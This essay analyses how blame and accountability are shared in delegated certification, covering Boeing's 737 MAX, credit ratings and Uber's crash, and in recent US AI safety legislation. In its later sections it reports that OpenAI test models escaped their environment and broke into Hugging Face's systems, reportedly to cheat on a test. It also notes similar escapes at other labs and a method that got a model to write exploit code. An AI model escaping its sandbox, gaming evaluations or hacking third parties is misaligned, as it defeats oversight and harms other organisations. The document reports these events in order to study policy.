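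Boeing's chief executive lost his job in December 2019, and in 2021 the company agreed to pay about $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge. Only about a tenth of that was a criminal fine, and most of the rest was compensation for airlines. In the settlement, the Justice Department blamed two technical pilots for deceiving the FAA and said senior management had not facilitated the deception. But Teal told the House committee's staff that avoiding simulator training was a "design objective" of the whole program, so if the pilots misled the FAA, they were pursuing a goal their superiors had set.

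### The door plug

In 2020 Congress tightened delegated certification by requiring manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems such as MCAS, and requiring the FAA to approve each manufacturer employee who would act on the FAA's behalf. FAA (2026) confirms that Boeing had already lost the right to issue airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019. Each finished plane needs its own certificate, in addition to the approval of its design.

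The FAA itself must therefore have issued the certificate for the Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 that lost a door plug (a panel that fills an unused exit) in flight in January 2024. The airline had received the plane only three months earlier. Eight people had minor injuries.

The NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025) explains that Boeing workers opened the plug to repair rivets and closed it the next day without the four bolts that held it in place. None of the specialists who were supposed to do this was at work when the plug was closed. A record of the work was required and should have triggered an inspection, but nobody created the record, so there was no inspection.

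The NTSB named Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight of factory workers as the probable cause. It also found that the FAA had failed to make Boeing correct repeated problems of this kind. Investigators never learned who had put the plug back without its bolts, according to Michigan Public (2025), so there was no obvious worker to blame.

The case shows the limits of having a regulator sign instead of the company. An inspector who checked the finished plane would have had to look behind the cabin wall to see that the bolts were missing. Putting an inspector on the factory floor, or keeping a complete record of the repair, would have given a better chance of catching the mistake.

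The FAA used much the same reasoning when it gave Boeing back the power to issue airworthiness certificates. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued them in alternate weeks, which FAA (2025) said would free inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly. In July 2026 the FAA let Boeing issue the certificates for all 737 MAX and 787 planes, because the two sides' checks had produced comparable findings. *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) reported that the FAA had also raised its limit on 737 MAX production from 38 planes a month to 47 over the previous year.

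Alternating weeks made the comparison fairer than most, since the same factory built the planes under the same management. But Boeing knew that the FAA would compare the results, and would have been careful while its powers depended on them. Both sides' final checks could miss a fault like the missing bolts, so the two could agree and both be wrong. The trial also covered only finished planes, whereas the problems with MCAS began in the design.

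### Credit ratings before 2008

Boeing's employees had formal authority to act for a regulator. Credit rating agencies acquired a similar power while insisting they were only giving opinions.

Credit rating agencies began by selling investors their views on which bonds were safe. In the 1930s, American regulators barred banks from buying bonds that the agencies considered speculative. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began using ratings from only a few recognized agencies to decide how much capital stockbrokers needed. A good rating was now worth paying for even if it gave investors no new information, because it legally permitted them to hold a bond or made holding it cheaper. The law professor Frank Partnoy calls this a "regulatory license".

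A 2001 rule shows how much the license could be worth. Banks generally needed $4 of capital for every $100 of home loans they held, but only $1.60 for every $100 of mortgage securities with one of the two highest ratings. A bank with $100 million of capital could therefore hold $2.5 billion of loans or $6.25 billion of top-rated securities made from such loans.

Congress set up the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission to investigate the causes of the crisis. *The Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (2011) found that the rating agency Moody's gave its highest rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. In 2006 it gave that rating to about 30 every working day, and it later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities given the top rating that year.

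Moody's knew less about these securities than its ratings implied. It had rated nearly 19,000 securities backed by subprime loans, which go to borrowers with weak credit, before it developed a model specifically for their risks. Its earlier model gave little weight to the possibility that house prices would fall nationwide. Moody's relied on the issuing banks for accurate information about the loans. Those banks also chose and paid Moody's, and former employees told the commission about pressure to keep the banks' business.

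Investors and regulators still relied on the ratings. Charles Prince, the former head of Citigroup, told the commission that $40 billion of top-rated securities on a $2 trillion balance sheet would not have attracted a chief executive's attention. Under the capital rule, regulators also treated the rating as evidence of safety. When Congress gave the SEC more power over the agencies in 2006, it barred the SEC from regulating their rating methods.

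It is hard to tell whether bankers trusted the ratings or just found them convenient. Managers who bought a top-rated security had a lower capital requirement and could cite the rating in their defense if the security failed. They got these benefits whether or not they believed the rating, so the rule gave them little reason to examine the loans.

Credit rating agencies had little to fear from mistakes. They argued in court that their ratings were opinions protected by the right to free speech, and an SEC rule shielded them from a liability that accountants faced for errors in securities offering documents. Standard & Poor's eventually paid about $1.4 billion to settle government claims over its ratings, and Moody's paid about $864 million. No senior executive at either went to prison. After Congress increased the agencies' liability in 2010, they became more cautious but apparently no more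 accurate.

The license can't be the whole explanation, because the same agencies had the same legal status when they rated ordinary corporate bonds, and those ratings held up much better. Mortgage securities were newer and more complicated, and a few large banks issued many of them and could take their business to a competing agency. The commission's six Democratic appointees endorsed the report and its four Republican appointees dissented, but three of the dissenters also listed credit rating failures among the causes of the crisis.

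In 2010 Congress told regulators to stop relying on credit ratings in their rules. An AI law could create the same problem if it gave a safe harbor to any developer with a certificate from a recognized auditor, because developers would have a reason to buy the certificate even if they learned nothing from the audit.

### Uber's test car

No outside reviewer had to approve Uber's self-driving system before the company tested it on public roads in Arizona. Uber relied on a human driver to watch the road and take over if the system failed. In March 2018, one of its cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe at night. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports the federal investigation.

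The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the system kept changing how it classified her, according to TTNews' *NTSB Slams Uber Self-Driving Car Unit’s Safety Culture*. Uber had not designed the system to consider pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* reports that the system identified a bicycle moving into the car's path only 1.2 seconds before the crash, too late to brake safely and avoid a collision.

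Uber had also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car while Uber's own system was driving. Volvo later simulated the crash 20 times with its braking switched on, and the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of the simulations. A few months before the crash, Uber had reduced its test crews from two people to one. Rafaela Vasquez, the only person in this car, was looking at a phone.

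The NTSB's three members voted unanimously that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road. They found that Uber contributed to the crash through poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers, and too little protection against "automation complacency", the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. They also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing factors.

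The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, put more emphasis on the company. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019) quotes Sumwalt calling the collision "the last link of a long chain" of decisions by an organization that did not make safety its top priority. Visual Expert, a website on human perception and accidents, called it surprising that the board accepted so much evidence against Uber yet named only the driver in the probable cause. In the door-plug case, the board had no individual to name, and it named Boeing's failures as the probable cause.

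Uber bore some of the cost of the crash, but only the driver faced criminal punishment. Arizona prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber. In 2020 they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash, according to FreightWaves' *Uber’s “inadequate safety culture” contributed to fatal crash*, and later sold its self-driving business.

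The NTSB also called for a federal review before companies test automated vehicles on public roads, according to ETSC's *“Inadequate safety culture” contributed to fatal Uber automated test vehicle crash* (2019). A reviewer might have found the gap in the car's design by asking how the car would respond to a pedestrian outside a crosswalk, but not by asking only whether a trained driver would be present.

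### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a person can similarly absorb the blame for an automated system they had little control over, which protects the system's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light in the control room suggested it had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve. Official accounts criticized the operators, who had acted on misleading information from equipment others had designed.

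Vasquez fits this description only in part. Uber, not Vasquez, chose the software, disabled the emergency braking and left one person to do a monotonous job. But Vasquez could have watched the road and braked, and police concluded that an attentive driver could have avoided the crash. Vasquez may therefore have been partly at fault and still have absorbed blame that belonged to others.

The 737 MAX pilots fit it better. Boeing counted on them to correct a false activation of MCAS within seconds, but its manual did not mention MCAS. After the crashes, some people questioned the pilots' skill and suggested that American-trained crews would have coped. The pilots did have a way to stop MCAS. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same failure on the same plane and landed safely because a third pilot in the cockpit recognized what was happening and told them which switches to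 use.

Forkner's case is more ambiguous. Prosecutors tried to hold the chief technical pilot criminally responsible for a deception that also served the company's goals, but Forkner had some power. The House committee found that Forkner had strongly opposed simulator training and had talked at least one airline out of it. The acquittal also shows that an attempt to blame one person can fail.

### Can human overseers catch errors?

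Many laws assume that a person can correct an algorithm's mistakes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the public policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 such policies. Some require a person to make the final decision, while others require that staff be able to overrule the algorithm or understand its advice.

Green compared policies that require people to oversee algorithms with research on how people use algorithms, and found that people generally can't do what the policies ask. They follow bad advice, reject good advice and often can't tell the two apart. Explanations of an algorithm's reasoning don't reliably help, and can make people trust wrong answers more. A policy that assumes effective oversight may therefore make a faulty algorithm seem acceptable, and leave the staff member who failed to correct it to take the blame for decisions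 the agency and the software company made.

Newer experiments support part of Green's argument. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
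|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong grade more than half the time. The test used a small number of scans, and radiologists may be more careful with real patients. They may also become less careful after a system has been right for months, as Uber's drivers apparently did.

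*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone. Working together tended to help when the person was better alone and to hurt when the AI was. As AI systems improve, a human checker may therefore correct fewer mistakes and introduce more. But these experiments mostly measured average performance, and a checker who makes it slightly worse could still be worth having if they stop a rare disaster.

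Green proposes that an agency first show that an algorithm suits the task and that its staff can supervise it effectively, and then submit both claims to public review. He does not conclude that governments should remove people from decisions. Applied to safe harbors, his proposal would require verification that the person supervising the system can catch errors, rather than just the presence of a person on paper. Uber could have met the presence requirement on the night of the crash. To meet the stricter requirement, it could have staged faults on a test track and measured how often lone drivers noticed them after several uneventful hours.

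### What investigations can't establish

Investigators know the outcome, which makes the danger look more obvious than it was. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. Of those deciding in advance, 24% thought it should. Others were told that a flood had already happened and asked whether the city had been negligent, and 57% thought it should have taken the precaution.

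*Unsafe at any AUC* argues that people knew about the hazards behind many famous disasters but did not act on them. The emails about MCAS are an example. But a large engineering program produces many warnings, and investigators seldom count the ones that came to nothing. If Boeing's engineers had raised 1,000 equally serious concerns and only one led to a crash, ignoring that one would look less reckless than it does when viewed in isolation.

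Hindsight distorts some kinds of evidence less than others. Boeing's minutes from June 2013 recorded that calling MCAS new might lead to more certification and training, so we can see what staff were trying to avoid without relying on later knowledge. Hindsight is much more likely to distort judgments about whether Teal should have asked more questions, or whether the FAA should have grounded the plane after one crash.

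Studying only failures can also make ignorance look like a cause when it isn't. Suppose 60% of all approvals come from people who lack some important fact, but this has no effect on safety. Three unrelated accidents would still all involve such an approval about 22% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). Three accidents with a poorly informed signer are therefore weak evidence that ignorance caused them, unless investigators can trace the steps from the missing fact to the harm. They could do this quite well for MCAS and much less well for the financial crisis, which had many more causes.

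Commercial aviation also became very safe while regulators were delegating certification. When JATR reported in 2019, the five-year average worldwide was one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights, and one passenger had died in an accident on an American airline in more than ten years. That record would be very hard to explain if having employees act for the regulator inevitably led to dangerous planes.

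The record doesn't prove that delegation made flying safer either. Engines, pilot training and air traffic control all improved, and airlines learned from pilots' reports of their own mistakes. Manufacturers also have strong reasons to prevent crashes, because investigators can usually trace a crash to a particular aircraft model, and airlines can stop buying it. Delegation may work well only where failures are that easy to trace. An AI developer whose employees acted for a regulator might face less of this pressure if nobody could trace the harm its model caused.

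Researchers could separate these explanations by selecting approvals at random, including many that never led to an accident, and finding out what each signer knew. They could then compare approvals by company employees with those by government staff for products of similar difficulty. If uninformed signers were just as common among products with good safety records, the signers' lack of information would matter less than the investigations suggest.

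## The drafting record of AI safety laws

Bills and amendments are free of hindsight because their drafters, unlike accident investigators, do not know how events will turn out. These documents also record which protection a drafter offered, to whom, and in return for what.

Bills are better evidence of what drafters did than of why they did it. Legislators can vote for the same sentence for different reasons, and lobbyists give the reasons that sound best in public. The texts can show that a drafter accepted documents where the bill could have required an independent check, or that a right to sue disappeared between two versions. To learn why, we rely on the order of events and on what people said at the time. Almost nobody has studied blame in AI lawmaking directly, so the evidence is mostly bills, testimony and news reports.

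### The Illinois liability shield

State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced SB 3444 in February 2026, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Under the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a developer "shall not be held liable for critical harms" that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if it met two conditions:

- It had published a safety and security protocol, and had followed it before releasing the model.
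- It published a report when it released the model, summarizing its risk assessments and what it had done about the risks it found.

A critical harm meant death or serious injury for at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The model also had to have caused or enabled the harm, either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. The shield covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations or more than $100 million of computing.

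Ordinary liability applied below those thresholds, so victims' families could sue a careless developer for negligence if its model killed 99 people but not if it killed 100.

The second condition is a paper condition. The first is harder to classify, because a developer that broke its own protocol would lose the shield. But the developer wrote the protocol, and the bill required it only to summarize its tests, its danger thresholds and the actions it "may take" on reaching them. The developer also had to state whether it would use outside evaluators, but could answer no. In the earlier example, the precaution cost 4 and the documents cost 1, so keeping the shield would cost 5 for a developer that promised the precaution and 1 for a developer that left it out. The bill therefore gave developers a reason to promise little, although leaving out an obvious precaution might have counted as reckless.

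Developers could also avoid the two conditions. The conditions did not apply to a new model if the developer foresaw no material difference in abilities or risks from one it had already evaluated. A developer with a similar protocol could also avoid them by agreeing to follow the European Union's code for general-purpose models, or by signing an agreement that let a federal agency test its models. The exemption for signing that agreement did not depend on the test results.

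OpenAI supported the bill. Its spokesperson Jamie Radice said that "approaches like this" reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*). Caitlin Niedermeyer, who testified for the company, warned of a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" and asked for a federal framework.

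Anthropic opposed the bill. Cesar Fernandez, who handles its relations with state governments, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Munis 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). The law professor Gabriel Weil told Munis that developers would get nearly total protection from liability for extreme events in return for a very weak requirement. Anat Lior, another law professor, objected to the standard of fault. Lior said that companies that do highly dangerous things usually have to pay for the harm whatever their state of mind, and that it would be very hard to prove a developer had acted intentionally.

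The text mostly supports the critics. A limit on liability for catastrophes can be defensible. American law limits what nuclear plant operators must pay after an accident, but it makes them carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund for victims. SB 3444 required neither. Its supporters also could not argue that developers were too poor for liability near the $1 billion threshold to matter. Investors valued Anthropic at $900 billion in May 2026, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*. Liability gives a company that rich a strong reason to take precautions, and a shield whose conditions can be met with paperwork would remove much of that reason.

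### From immunity to audits

In May 2026, OpenAI's Niedermeyer wrote to the Illinois Senate, "We do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444." Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* published the testimony. Niedermeyer explained that OpenAI had backed the bill because it would help align state rules with emerging national standards. The company had not commented on the safe harbor, and some people had taken its silence for support.

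That explanation is hard to reconcile with the bill, which had almost no content apart from the shield. It described what a developer had to publish to earn immunity, but did not require any developer to publish a protocol or a report. The bill's sponsor had also called it "an initiative of OpenAI", according to Transformer.

Alignment with other rules was nevertheless a real aim, and it predated SB 3444. In August 2025, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2025), asked California's governor to let developers satisfy state law through federal or international frameworks, in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*. SB 3444 offered both routes. But a state can recognize other frameworks without granting immunity, and immunity in Illinois alone would have made state liability laws differ more.

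SB 3444 never came to a vote. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), the official record of the bill, shows that it went back to the Assignments committee on May 22. Days later the Illinois House unanimously passed SB 315, which OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, making Illinois the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains.

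The Illinois General Assembly's new *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* offers no immunity. From January 2028, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports any material departures from the law's requirements, and the lead auditor signs the report. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result.

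This audit comes closer to a verified condition than anything in SB 3444, since an outsider checks whether the developer did what it promised. But the audit covers only compliance, so a developer could pass with a weak framework. The developer also chooses the auditor, and the ban on fees that depend on the result does not stop it from hiring a friendlier firm the next year.

The state's emergency management agency can fine a developer $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement. Only the attorney general can seek the larger penalties, which are at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These penalties apply to failures such as skipping an audit or not following the developer's own framework. For the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. Liability for an accident could cost far more, but the law gives injured people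 no new right to sue and leaves their existing rights in place. Plaintiffs might even use a critical audit report as evidence.

Transformer traces Illinois's SB 315 to an earlier bill, SB 3261. According to Munis, that bill would have made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. The signed law has no such provision. We might expect a legislature that responded mainly to visible harm to keep it, since lawsuits over chatbots and children already had named victims and grieving parents. But legislators may have preferred to deal with children in a separate bill, as California did.

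### What California and New York left out

California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, two years earlier. According to The Verge, it would have imposed strict security requirements and legal liability on frontier developers. It would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, required yearly outside audits, and let the attorney general seek damages and court orders. OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic eventually backed it.

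Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 (The Verge, *California governor vetoes major AI safety bill*). He argued in his veto message that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. He then convened a group of experts, whose report became the basis of a new bill, SB 53. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and sponsored SB 53, said the new bill followed the experts' "trust, but verify" approach (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*).

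SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, but it does not require anyone outside the company to check that the framework is sound or that the company follows it. The drafters also left out liability for catastrophic harm, which Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* calls the most controversial part of SB 1047. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of the new law to lobbying by the technology industry.

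New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. The original version required outside audits, but legislators removed that requirement because of industry opposition, according to Transformer. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

Newsom's turn to experts resembles the commissions Weaver described, but a governor who sincerely thought SB 1047 was badly designed would have done the same. If Newsom wanted to avoid blame, he succeeded only for a time. When OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems and SB 53 turned out not to apply, Wiener said Newsom should have chosen the original bill (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

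### Who could stop a release

In California, New York and Illinois, no official has to approve a frontier model before its release, so nobody in government can be blamed for approving a dangerous one. This fits the theory of blame avoidance, but we would also expect it if state governments lacked people able to judge such models.

Federal negotiators have been more willing to give the government a veto. In September 2026, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were working on a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and would let the government block models it judged unsafe, subject to challenge in federal court. Stan (2026), relaying a Reuters report in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, adds that the bill would override state AI laws, and that the negotiators disagreed about who should run the tests and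 had published no text. Newsquawk, a news feed for investors, relayed a Punchbowl report that the senators had come close to a proposal but put it on hold because of disagreements with Anthropic.

Politico published Anthropic's own bill in October. The government could block a model only if it risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine developers and could accept payment from them as long as it did not affect the evaluators' independence. Tom's Hardware adds that the Commerce Department would in effect be the only agency able to stop a model, which would make it the obvious one to blame after an accident. Anthropic defended the proposals as "sensible policies" that Congress should act on.

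If a company can challenge a veto in court, as the Senate draft would allow, the burden of proof matters as much as the veto. In the first example of a reviewer's threshold, the public was better off without any product that had more than a 20% chance of being bad. If a court let the government block only products that were more likely than not to be bad, every product between 20% and 50% would go on sale. For a catastrophe, the best threshold would be far below 20%, so the gap would be wider. If the agency lost in court and the model later caused an accident, the agency could also say in its defense that it had tried to block the model.

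The European Union's AI Act protects developers differently. A developer that follows official European standards is legally presumed to comply with the parts of the Act those standards cover. Until there are standards for general-purpose models, developers can use the EU's code of practice to show that they comply. A regulator can still show that a developer broke the law, and injured people can still sue under national law. SB 3444, by contrast, would have given developers immunity from lawsuits if they promised to follow the same code.

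Even the European presumption can replace an outside check. A company that sells certain biometric systems may assess its own compliance if it has followed the official standards. Otherwise it must bring in an outside assessor.

| Law or bill | Latest status | Who can stop a release | Who can sue | Who answers if a reviewed model causes harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | A court, at the attorney general's request | The attorney general; injured people under existing law | The developer |
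| California SB 53 | In force | No official has a veto | The attorney general; injured people under existing law | The developer, under existing law |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | No official has a veto | The attorney general; injured people under existing law | The developer, under existing law |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Stalled in May 2026 | Nobody | For critical harms, injured people only if the developer was at least reckless or missed a condition | Mostly the victims |
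| Illinois SB 315 | Signed; audits start in 2028 | No official has a veto | The attorney general; injured people under existing law | The developer, under existing law |
| Senate draft | Under negotiation | The government, subject to challenge in court | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| Anthropic's bill | A proposal that Anthropic is lobbying for | The Commerce Department, if the model risks more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Unclear | Unclear |
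| EU AI Act | In force in stages | The European Commission can restrict or withdraw general-purpose models | Regulators; injured people under national law | The developer, under national law |

Preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, could change the last two columns without an explicit grant of immunity. In 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares with the state laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thinks it would do more harm than good as written because it overrides so much state law. A White House framework, as described by the law firm Proskauer, would go further in one respect by shielding developers from state penalties when other people use their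 models unlawfully.

In September 2025 Senator Ted Cruz proposed a regulatory safe harbor for AI developers, but three weeks later Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin proposed letting individuals sue developers in federal court, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025).

Officials do not always avoid responsibility either. According to Transformer, American intelligence agencies were trying in the spring of 2026 to take over the evaluation of frontier models from the Commerce Department's AI testing center. Their attempt fits Carpenter's theory of reputation better than blame avoidance, though the agencies may also have wanted to learn what the models could do.

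### Do rules follow incidents?

If lawmakers fear blame for visible harm, new rules should follow visible incidents and closely match what went wrong. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. They were reportedly looking for information that would let them cheat on a test. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days.

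California's law did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in, although OpenAI disclosed it. The Illinois law might not have covered it either. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes loss of control only if someone dies or is injured, and other harm only if it results from a catastrophic risk. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also count, but only if the episode shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue about whether the break-in met that test.

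On August 21, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53, a law it had lobbied against a year earlier. The amendment would require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. This requirement closely matched an incident that had just occurred. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development, which would cover failures that nobody had yet seen.

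The incident changed what OpenAI asked for, and the request partly matched the incident, as the theory predicts. The incident has produced little law so far. California's legislative session ended ten days after OpenAI's request. On September 9, Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up voluntary outside assessments, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors, CIO Dive reported. Both bills date from 2025, before the break-in, so it may have helped them pass but can't be why they were written.

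The main state laws fit the prediction worse, because governors signed all three before the break-in. According to the Illinois Senate Democrats, Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the Illinois law, said the aim was to put safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs". None of the three laws followed a disaster like thalidomide or the collapse of HIH.

The laws did follow public warnings. Bullock describes a remarkable shift in the debate after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. The shift was clearest among Trump administration officials who had spent months dismissing such risks. Fear of blame could explain this, since it is harder to plead ignorance after a public warning. But officials who had learned something from the warning would also have changed their minds. And if a warning counts as a visible incident, it is hard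 to think of a law that would contradict the prediction.

### Other explanations

Industry capture explains some of the record well. OpenAI promoted SB 3444, which would have protected it from lawsuits, and New York dropped audits from its law because of industry opposition. Tolomia reports that OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft together spent $50 million on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2025, though not only on AI. But companies do not always get what they want. SB 3444 died without a vote, and SB 315 passed the Illinois House unanimously although technology trade groups opposed it.

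Companies also want different things. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said that OpenAI's changes to SB 53 could create a "moat", because established firms can afford monitoring more easily than new ones. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, points out that OpenAI had argued a year earlier that large firms could absorb compliance costs that young ones often could not. Established firms' advantage would be fairly small for now, since SB 53's main duties apply only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. It would grow if California extended those duties to smaller firms.

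Kimura also thought stronger protections might be necessary, and that the two explanations could both be true. OpenAI said its new safeguards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it paused some work on a later model until it could improve security. It has since asked for mandatory national rules and backed four California bills, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. These actions look more like real concern than publicity. Still, a company that has already paid for safeguards loses little when the law requires them of everyone, so its support for such a law is weaker evidence of concern than its spending on them.

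Compromise is the simplest explanation for SB 53. Newsom had vetoed a bill that included liability. Wiener needed Newsom's signature, so he could have written a weaker law even if he preferred the stronger one throughout.

Fear of conflicting state laws explains the clauses that let developers comply with one set of rules by following another. OpenAI warned Newsom in 2025 that inconsistent standards would slow American companies down and help Chinese ones. The conflict has been smaller than OpenAI feared. The three state laws are so similar that they amount to a national standard in practice, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). SB 315 also accepts compliance with equivalent federal rules if those rules require outside audits. Fear of conflicting laws therefore can't explain a shield against lawsuits or the removal of audit requirements.

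Politicians may also have wanted credit. Transformer mentioned two polls in May 2026 that found overwhelming support for mandatory safety testing. The Daily Herald reported that at the signing of SB 315, Pritzker said the alternative was to let "a handful of actors" evade accountability and leave ordinary people with the costs. Weaver would expect fear of blame to matter more, but a unanimous vote for a popular bill helps politicians both win credit and avoid blame.

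Unpublished drafts and memos could help researchers tell some of these motives apart. If a sponsor's staff had included a state veto in a draft and then removed it, a memo about the cost of hiring evaluators would point to limited resources, and one about a company's objections would point to capture or compromise. A memo about who would have to testify after an accident would be evidence of blame avoidance.

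## AI reviews and audits in operation

Drafts and memos might explain why legislators chose a rule, but researchers have to watch people apply it to find out what it does. A review or audit can delay a release, lead a developer to add a safeguard, reveal a fault or end in a penalty. A scheme that does none of these may still protect the people who run it and the companies that pass from blame. By December 2026 a few AI schemes had a record to examine, though none was more than three and a half years old.

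### A voluntary review

In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examine their models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). President Trump planned to sign an order on such reviews that month but postponed it because of worries about American competitiveness. The order he signed on June 2 cut the proposed review period from 90 days to 30, as the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains.

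The order creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", according to the text quoted in Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*. But within four weeks the government had restricted models from two companies.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a few trusted partners |
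| June 12 | The Commerce Department bars foreigners from using either model, and Anthropic suspends both for everyone |
| June 26 | At the White House's request, OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. The government lets some American organizations use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | The Commerce Department lifts the controls on both Anthropic models |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns with a new safeguard |
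| July 9 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |

### Why the government stopped Fable

Before the launch, the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers helped Anthropic spend thousands of hours trying to get around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), nobody found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

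After the launch, the government learned that Amazon researchers had found a narrower method. They had prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities, and it wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. An administration official gave the government's reasons in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). Officials feared for national security, had failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release, and wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, reported that the White House also worried about China gaining access.

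These are legitimate reasons. If attackers could use a model to break into government computers, a delay of a few weeks while officials fixed the weak points could be justified even if no one feared blame.

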